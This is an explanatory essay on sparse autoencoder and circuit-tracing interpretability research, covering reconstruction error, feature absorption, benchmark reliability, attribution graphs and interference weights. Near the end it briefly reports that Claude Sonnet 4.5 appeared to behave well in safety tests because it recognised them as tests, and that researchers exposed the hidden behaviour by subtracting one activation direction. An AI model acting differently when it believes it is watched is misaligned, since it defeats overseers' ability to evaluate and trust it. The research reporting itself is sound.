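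Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried a more realistic baseline in the same year. They generated random activations with the same average and correlations as real ones, then moved each original activation towards one of these. This also subtracts part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the subtraction itself has a large effect on the output. They judged the earlier baseline flawed and replaced it with the difference between two generated activations, scaled to the length of the SAE's error.

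Lee and Heimersheim first reran Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens and got the same result. The gap mostly closed when they used the new baseline. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs of several sparsities changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount as the baseline did. The match was looser at other layers, and they did not explain why the layers differed.

The reply rebuts the claim that SAE errors are unusually bad, but it doesn't show that they are benign. If activations are sums of features, so is the difference between two activations, which is partly why Lee and Heimersheim chose their baseline. If the residual contains real features, as Engels and colleagues hold, we would expect SAE errors to disturb the model as much as such a difference does. The comparison can't confirm that the residual contains real features, because a different kind of error might happen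 to disturb the model just as much.

### Why an SAE might leave things out

One proposed cause is dense structure. SAEs are designed on the assumption that few features are active at a time, so they are poorly suited to properties that are nearly always present. Gao and colleagues found that the two most active latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs tracked position in the text, one rising towards the end and the other towards the beginning. Each was active on 35 to 40% of tokens, but seemed like it should have been active on more. They think the limit of *k* latents probably cut off the lower values. If so, that part of the signal would be left in the reconstruction error.

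Training won't necessarily correct such omissions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out when an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature. One sufficient condition is that the feature varies widely while each existing latent is off. Hierarchical features behave differently. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent has to absorb some of the labrador direction into that latent, even if the two directions are at right angles.

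The second candidate is that some features aren't single directions. Researchers have found that some models represent the days of the week in order on a circle, which an SAE can only approximate with straight directions. If the SAE spaces its latents evenly around a circle and only the nearest one fires, 8 latents would leave about 5% of the circle's variance unexplained, and 24 would leave about 0.6%. Curvature alone therefore doesn't set a minimum error, because the SAE can keep adding latents to the circle, but this can leave fewer latents for rarer features.

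Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this worry into a model of how SAEs allocate their latents. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of lying along one line. Feature *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ* and receives *nᵢ* latents, and its loss *Lᵢ* depends on how many it has. Training chooses the allocation that minimises

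*p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + …

with the total number of latents fixed at *N*. An ordinary feature needs one latent, and further latents are useless to it. If all features are like this, the SAE simply learns the *N* most common ones. For a manifold the loss may instead fall gradually, as *n*^(−*β*), so that every extra latent helps a little.

If a manifold occurs in 10% of activations, with *β* = 0.1 and 100 latents already assigned to it, a 101st latent would lower the expected loss by about 0.00006. Assigning that latent to an ordinary feature that occurs once in a million activations would lower the loss by at most 0.000001. Training would therefore assign the latent to the manifold, and the rare feature would stay in the residual.

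Whether this becomes a serious problem depends on how quickly features become rare. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^(−(1 + *α*)). If *α* is smaller than *β*, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If *β* is smaller, and all features are manifolds of this kind, the number found grows only as *N*^((1 + *β*)/(1 + *α*)). With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times larger would find only about 29 times as many features. Even one manifold can greatly reduce the number found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and *β* was far below *α*, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

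Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this position, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of most manifolds. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile them, and the loss soon stopped falling. This gives a reason for doubt, since if features in language models also vary in strength, manifolds may take up few extra latents. Their model also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which superposition rules out.

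Some of the residual comes from faults in fitting rather than from the shape of features. The L1 penalty in early SAEs pushes all latent values towards zero, so reconstructions come out too small. Another fault is that many latents die. Gao and colleagues point out that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were alive, and in their own tests up to 90% died when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by changing the initial weights and adding a term to the loss. The group largely solved these ordinary engineering problems, but the constant remained in the curves fitted to the improved SAEs.

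The model may also build some features over several layers, while an SAE is trained on only one. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes an experiment on how Gemma 2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Deleting the residual errors from the relevant circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of SAE latents in later layers brought it back completely. The investigators suggest that the errors may contain partly built versions of the later features. They tried to test this with a dictionary trained across layers but got stuck on the training, so the explanation remains a guess based on one grammatical task.

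### What people mean by "dark matter"

Researchers often call the residual "dark matter", but they now use the name for several quantities. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic used it in July 2024 when discussing the very large number of rare features that SAEs might be missing. Engels and colleagues apply it to all the unexplained variance in an activation, whatever its source. In studies of circuits, the unexplained quantity may be the share of influence on the output that passes through the error terms, or the share of prompts for which the researchers can't find a satisfying explanation.

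Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. In Anthropic's later circuit work on a smaller model, 39% of the weighted influence ran through error terms. These two figures are close but not comparable, because the first is a share of variance in activations and the second is a share of influence along paths through a graph. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that they got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No formula converts either of the first two figures into the other or into a share of prompts.

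The choice of measure can change how good even a single SAE looks. Gao and colleagues substituted the output of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and compared the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction would score well. The group preferred a measure based on training compute. A model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 with the SAE substituted in would need about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

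FVU has a weakness of its own, because it gives large activations the most weight. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position in a text is more than ten times as long as the others. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct it with unusually low relative error, yet replacing it with its reconstruction at those layers harms predictions more than doing the same at other positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all the variation lies along one direction, infinitely many SAEs reconstruct it perfectly, and their latents can point almost anywhere. For example, an SAE can reconstruct (2, 0) from two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a value of 2. The FVU is zero, but if a researcher deletes one latent to see what it does, the result is (1, 1.73) or (1, −1.73), most of which lies in a direction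 absent from the original.

As of late 2026, researchers have no accepted explanation for the constant in the fitted curves. The theory of superposition puts limits on how well a linear method can separate overlapping features, but an SAE's encoder isn't linear, and nobody has derived the constant from those limits. Engels and colleagues can measure how much of the residual a linear formula predicts, but they can't list the features the residual contains. Their estimate of the dense component also depends on assuming that no linear formula predicts the error the SAE introduces. A researcher who finds that an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained still can't tell how much of that a larger dictionary would recover, or whether the missing part includes a feature that matters for safety.

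## Whether the recovered features are the right ones

An SAE with no reconstruction error could still have the wrong latents, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Sharkey and colleagues make validation the third step of reverse engineering, after decomposing a network and describing its parts. Researchers always expected to check their descriptions, but they underestimated how much work it would take to find reliable checks.

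Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (May 2024), seven months after Anthropic's one-layer result. Researchers train SAEs because nobody knows a language model's true features. The training loss and the usual scores are therefore proxies for finding those features, and a researcher with a new SAE design cannot directly show that it is better than the old one.

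### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can reconstruct well with the wrong units. One common fault is splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for cats, while a larger one has separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Each of these is easy to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault at all, but it makes the number of features a researcher finds depend on the size of the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues found a worse form in GPT-2 small, where SAEs used many more than two latents for a property with only two values, and these latents had no clear interpretation.

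The other fault is absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a latent fires on words that begin with "e", except for "elephant", which has its own latent.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "begins with e" has the direction (1, 0) and "elephant" has the direction (0, 1). An ordinary word beginning with "e" produces the activation (1, 0), and "elephant" produces (1, 1) because it has both features. A dictionary with the two true directions reconstructs "elephant" by setting both latents to 1, for a total of 2. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, the SAE can reconstruct "elephant" by setting that latent to 1.41 and the first to zero. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. A simple encoder can produce the required values,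 because ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) gives the first latent a value of 1 for the ordinary word and 0 for "elephant". Capping the number of active latents doesn't prevent the problem. If only one can be active, the dictionary with the true directions can't reconstruct "elephant" accurately, while the absorbing one still can.

Absorption only requires that one feature never occur without the other. It doesn't require superposition, since the two features in the example are at right angles in two dimensions. If the general latent stood for requests to cause harm and the specific one for requests about a particular poison, a safety monitor that checked only the general latent would miss requests about that poison.

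Matryoshka SAEs are designed to discourage absorption. Training penalizes reconstruction error for the first part of the dictionary alone, as well as for the whole dictionary. Suppose the first part contains only the "begins with e" latent. On "elephant", the squared error of that part is 2 if the latent is 0 and 1 if the latent is 1, so training now favors making the latent fire.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. This casts doubt on the idea that the latents are the model's own units. The other 70% are not necessarily wrong, however, because a model may have far more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run may find a different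 selection.

### Scoring a dictionary without an answer key

The standard collection of tests is SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, it covers over 200 dictionaries for two small language models, with seven architectures, three widths and six levels of sparsity, and scores them on eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues reported that widening a dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction but worsened absorption in every architecture except Matryoshka. A researcher who chose a width by reconstruction alone would therefore tend to get a dictionary with more absorption.

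Three of the tests matter most for what came later. In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict whether the latent activates on other texts. Sparse probing picks the few latents that best separate texts with some property from texts without it, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the property from those latents. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another. An edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris" succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

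In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a dictionary could score on such tests if training could not change its most important parts. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one baseline and the encoder's in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows averages over three training runs for one architecture, with about 74,000 latents, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

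| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing (one latent) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The group's summary reports that its baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing, where only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE. Across several layers, models and architectures, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

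The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have an orthogonal component of 0.6, so training can determine up to 36% of its squared length. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves about 10% to training. With that limit, the decoder scored 0.68 on causal editing, still close to the trained SAE.

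A frozen decoder is also a weak control for automated interpretability. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and both frozen-decoder baselines train the encoder normally. Freezing the encoder is a stronger control, and only about 30% of the latents then scored above 0.7. So training affects the score, but a high score is weak evidence that the decoder's directions are ones the model itself uses.

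Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery with artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. Each activation combined an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

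The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in an easier version where all features were equally common. In that version another architecture, BatchTopK, explained about two thirds of the variance but found just 3 of the 3,200 directions, which shows that an architecture can get a respectable reconstruction score while missing nearly all the directions. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, which real features don't, so the percentages can't be applied to a language model.

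### Where trained dictionaries win

Random dictionaries do much worse when a test limits how many latents a researcher may change. The best-known test of this kind uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Researchers had already identified the circuit that produces this answer, and Makelov and colleagues used it to test SAEs. They measured how closely swapping a few latents could reproduce the effect of substituting activations from a prompt with one property changed, such as the name of the person receiving the book.

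*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported an earlier version of this kind of test, in which editing SAE latents took fewer changes than editing principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Shi and colleagues report that frozen random dictionaries perform worse than trained ones on this kind of sparse control but come close on several other tests.

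The limit matters because an edit that uses only a few directions needs those directions to be good. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, the closest of 74,000 random directions to a given target would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, and so would account for less than 1% of the target's squared length. A researcher could still build the desired change from a large number of random directions, and Makelov and colleagues had warned that editing becomes trivial if this is allowed.

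Makelov and colleagues also built a dictionary from labels for the two names and their order, and in this test it controlled the model better than the trained SAEs did. They found that an SAE tends to learn only the stronger of two relevant properties, even when the difference in strength is slight, and called this occlusion.

Chess provides another test with known answers, because a model that predicts legal moves has to keep track of the board. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best SAEs reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Supervised classifiers scored 0.98. But these scores can easily mislead. At the model's first layer, where there was little board information to find, SAEs still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. The score fell to 0.01 when the experimenters excluded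 those squares.

### Auditing the tests

By 2026, researchers had to test the benchmarks as well as the SAEs. Chanin audited six of SAEBench's metrics by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking them through training, and comparing them with true quality on artificial data. Two of them, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), failed badly. For SCR, researchers train a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data where all the doctors are men, then measure how much of the bias disappears when they delete the latents linked to gender. For TPP, they delete the latents that matter most to one classifier and check that related classifiers still work.

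When researchers deleted 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, Chanin tested a perfect dictionary made from the true features. Even at SCR's standard setting of 10 deleted latents, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this dictionary. At the same setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. TPP was also noisy. With 50 deleted latents, its average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

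Sparse probing did better, with scores that mostly rose with the quality of the SAE's directions. For features within the SAE's reach, the rank correlations were 0.48 to 0.87, where 1 means that both measures put the SAEs in the same order. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored close to the maximum on detecting single features, above 0.99, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of the original five.

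In the original version of the test, which uses one latent, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the comparison to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 between their trained and random dictionaries. They averaged three runs, which helps, but the test is not precise enough to measure a gap of this size well.

Small improvements are harder still to detect. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each and found that on several metrics, including SCR, TPP and single-latent probing, a different SAE scored best in each round. A group that ran the benchmark once could easily adopt a design because of a lucky seed. The audit leaves out the absorption score, which measures one fault rather than overall quality, so it is not evidence for or against the SAEBench result on width.

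An SAE can also score well on average while the latents that a researcher will meet most often are poor. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the ten latents that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the total latent activity on an input, and for over 30% in some SAEs. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that contribute most were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Korznikov and colleagues tested automated interpretability on 200 latents sampled from 74,000, and a sample of that size has less than a 3% chance of including any of the top ten.

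### Simpler methods as rivals

Other researchers set aside the question of true features and tested whether SAEs help with a practical task. The results were mostly discouraging. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that use SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the original activations. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE versions did worse when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data, all conditions in which one might have expected a good set of features to help.

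In the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs were also worse at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Prompting the model worked better, and so did using the difference in means. This is a direction found by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a safety-relevant classification task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

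*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a later test of controlling which language a model writes in, the difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the original activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. But the two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

A latent that fires on French text may not make the model write French, so a researcher who picks latents by what activates them may pick poor ones for steering. Picking them by their effect on the output could improve steering without any change to the SAE. The SAE may also lack a suitable latent. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on general text usually have no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data do. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent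 that tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels.

If a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, the score is not evidence that the trained dictionary is good or bad. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs as such. But if logistic regression beats an SAE on a fair test, the SAE has failed at that task, though its latents might still be the model's real features. Logistic regression also needs someone to name the concept and label examples of it, so it can't replace an SAE when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

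Success at a task doesn't show that the recovered features are the right ones either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from another paper led by Makelov, in which an edit changed a model's answer by a route the model had not been using. Suppose the first of two neurons tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is normally inactive. Their activations are (0, 0) on one prompt and (2, 0) on another. A researcher who copies the second prompt's value along the direction (0.71, 0.71) into the first gets (1, 1). This activates the second neuron, which was inactive on both prompts, and changes the answer, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to reach its answer. To rule this out, researchers have to trace which features influence one another in the unedited model.

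## From features to circuits, and the decision whether to continue

Even a correct list of features would not explain a model's answer, because features produce answers by acting on one another. The second step of the 2020 circuits plan was to read the connections between features from the weights. Anthropic published its main attempt at this step in a commercial language model in March 2025, nearly 18 months after its one-layer SAE result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method and tested it on a small 18-layer model, and a companion study applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how latents affect one another on one prompt at a time, rather than reading the connections from the weights alone as the plan had proposed. To do so, they set aside parts of the computation that later became separate research problems.

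### How an attribution graph works

An SAE only reconstructs an activation, so it can't show what an MLP layer does to its input. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, with few latents active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP layers with this transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

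The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. With 10 million latents, it predicted the same next token as the 18-layer original on about half of the test prompts. The group had excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, on which it was more than 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore built a closer copy of the model. They added back whatever the transcoder missed at each MLP layer. They also froze the attention patterns, which set how much each word draws on each earlier word, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, both at their values in the original model. This local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt, and only because what they added back makes up every difference.

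Once these parts are frozen, the influences on a latent add up. The edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation multiplied by the total weight of the routes between them. If one latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.1, their target receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An attribution graph shows these edges between the words of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the group prunes it. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

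In the graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit along one route and the approximate size of the sum along others, then combines them into 95. A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the group tested this one by suppressing latents in that model. Without the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Without those for a final 9, it should have answered 92, as if adding 6 to 6, but it answered 91, so the graph was a good but imperfect account of the model.

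### Why the model looks where it looks

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the answer to the earlier "Sally", which is obvious from the prompt, but doesn't show how the model picked that word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here, since earlier researchers had explained this kind of copying in two-layer models. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and omits the step that selects 1945. The team found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

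The group had knowingly postponed work on attention. Anthropic's earlier work on small transformers had separated what a head moves from why it attends where it does. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention* that the team had made attention superposition a priority the year before and had since tried several ideas. Attention selection was therefore a known step that the group had underrated, and the graphs showed how often the explanation depended on it.

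Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a partial remedy. A head scores each earlier word by combining the activation at the current word, *x*_q, with the activation at the earlier word, *x*_k:

score = *x*_qᵀ*Mx*_k

*M* is a table of fixed weights. If each activation is a sum of latent directions, plus a bias and an error, the score splits into one term for every pair of components. With 100 active latents at each word, the researcher has 10,000 pairs of latents to sort by size for a single head.

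On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the largest terms showed heads attending to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the group removed the latents for such names from the heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. The group had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

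With this method, Kamath and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that some heads respond when a property fits its object and others respond when it doesn't. They had supposed that the model, when asked whether a banana is yellow, would work out the colour and compare it with the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to the heads flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check simple sums. This agrees with other researchers' earlier discovery of "consistency heads" in open models.

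How much attention a head gives a word depends on the scores of competing words as well as the word's own score. A word with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other word scores 0, but 12% if the other word scores 4. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every word, but they have to look for the important competing words by hand. Their method also uses SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders. Influences through MLP layers are therefore no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

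The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has tried representing attention with sparse units as well as replacing the MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. But the older method of freezing attention patterns is still in use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026) uses it and acknowledges that its graphs omit the effects of features on those patterns.

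### Errors with no explanation behind them

An error node carries what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and one word. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error node has to stop there. In a circuit, the error that SAEs leave at a single layer becomes a gap in the chain of causes, and a long chain can have many such gaps.

Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score to measure the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, while the latent gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. With 10 million latents, the group reports scores of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer.

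Errors are more common on some prompts than others. In one example, a user asks for password-stealing software in a scrambled mix of capital and lowercase letters, and the model refuses. Almost every node at the scrambled words is an error node, so nobody can trace what caused the refusal. The reconstruction is probably poor because the prompt is unlike most of the text the transcoder learned from. This is a problem for safety work because attackers deliberately write unusual prompts. Error nodes also limited the later work on attention. Kamath and colleagues found that heads on the multiple-choice question attend to an option partly because a "correct answer" latent is active there, but because of errors they couldn't trace how the model had computed that latent from the question.

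Even a graph without errors could describe the wrong mechanism, because a transcoder learns to match the outputs of MLP layers and may compute them differently from the model. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders at each layer showed a chain of "Copenhagen" latents that activated a "Denmark" latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into a few early latents, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An outside replication, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, found that the method uncovers interesting structure, but also found hints that the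 transcoder may divide up a mechanism differently from the model.

Going back to neurons as the units of analysis avoids reconstruction error. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits over MLP neurons, changing only the backward calculation that assigns credit and leaving the model's forward computation intact. However, in tests by Ameisen and colleagues, even thresholded neurons, with weak activations set to zero, were substantially less interpretable than transcoder latents.

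### Weights that are not connections

The 2020 plan was to find circuits that hold across inputs, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt. One possible next step is to compute the weight between every pair of latents, which doesn't depend on the prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues computed these weights for a latent that prepares the model to name a game, many of its strongest connections were to latents with no clear relation to games.

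Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain why. They reuse the toy network from the 2022 work on superposition but treat it as a very simple circuit whose job is to connect each feature to itself. Take three features that share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. The weight between any two features is the dot product of their directions:

| | To first | To second | To third |
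|---|---|---|---|
| From first | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From second | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From third | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The −0.5s in this table serve no function in the network, though a researcher might take them to mean that each feature suppresses the other two. They appear only because three directions don't fit at right angles in a plane, and the ReLU removes their effect when one feature is active alone. Olah and colleagues call such entries interference weights. So even with exactly the right features, the weights between them include both connections the network uses and by-products of superposition.

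Researchers trained two copies of a toy network, which had 100 features and 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The real weights were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's 2023 one-layer SAE study had found a similar pattern in a language model, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

Discarding small weights does not always remove interference. In a more elaborate toy network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size. A principled alternative is to delete each weight and see whether the network's loss increases, but for the 30 million latents of Anthropic's largest transcoder, that would mean testing about 900 trillion pairs.

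Researchers therefore use estimates that need less computation. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by the source latent's average activation, where inputs count for more if the target is strongly active on them. A weight of 3 between latents that never fire together then counts as 0, while a weight of 0.1 counts as 0.5 if the source averages 5. This method removed many irrelevant connections from the game latent. But the estimate can depend more on which latents fire together than on the network's own connections, as it does for the second weight. It also discards a real connection when one latent always prevents another from firing, since those two never fire together.

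The approach works better on a narrow subject. In an analysis of 10,000 addition prompts, limited to latents active on at least ten of them, most connections made sense. For instance, the latents for answers ending in 5 received input from the latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence. They think interference may be the main obstacle to analysing a whole model. They suspect, though they aren't fully convinced, that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights because these weights don't help the model. But the weights may contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, ignoring the weights would be risky.

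This step fits the definition of an unanticipated subproblem better than any other that circuit tracing exposed. The 2020 plan assumed that researchers who had the right features could read circuits from the weights, and it allowed no time for separating real weights from false ones. But the problem did not surprise Anthropic's team in 2025, because they had worried about it since before the toy-model paper of 2022. They say they studied attribution graphs, now the best-known product of circuit research, primarily to avoid this problem.

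### How much the graphs explain

Anthropic's researchers estimated that they got a satisfying account of about a quarter of their prompts. They chose the prompts and judged the accounts themselves, so the figure is not a success rate on a benchmark. They added that even the successes captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

A test from May 2026 roughly measures a different ability, predicting which latent matters. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, start with two latents that both respond to "green" and promote green-related words. When the model is asked the colour of grass, inhibiting one latent changes its answer to red, but inhibiting the other does not. The second latent feeds circuits for colour codes, and inhibiting it changes the model's answer about the code for green.

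They then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike latents, in which only one changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activate each latent, it scored 0.457. Adding the words that each latent directly promotes improved the score only to 0.446, while adding the later latents it connects to instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355, which in a group of five corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 by chance.

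The connections help only a little, and ten groups is a small sample. The near-chance score for activation examples may not be typical, because Goel and colleagues chose latents whose activation examples look alike. Still, the test shows that a plausible description of a latent can predict its effects poorly, even when the description includes part of the latent's circuit.

### Change the goal or keep going

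By late 2025, interpretability researchers had a longer list of required steps than in 2020, and they disagreed about whether to work through it. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on the safe development of AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and measure progress on proxy tasks. These are tasks researchers can test today, such as uncovering a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

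Some of the team's reasons were the obstacles already described. Reconstruction error showed no sign of going away, superposition extended across layers, and models compensated for the interventions used to study them. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many turns, so the full algorithm extends far beyond a single prediction.

They also complained that they had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and afterwards could not say what a lower error was worth. They learned much more from trying SAEs on tasks, though the results were mostly discouraging. Their favourite example of making progress without a full account of the model comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in safety tests because it identified them as tests. Researchers exposed some of the hidden bad behaviour by subtracting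 a single direction derived from one pair of prompts, and SAEs had done no better than this simple method.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of SAE scaling, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself rather than for his team. He argued that researchers who understand a mechanism can tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. They can also tell why a safety method works, and so have some warning before it fails on a new kind of model. Understanding the mechanism is like finding a program's fault with a debugger instead of changing settings until the program runs.

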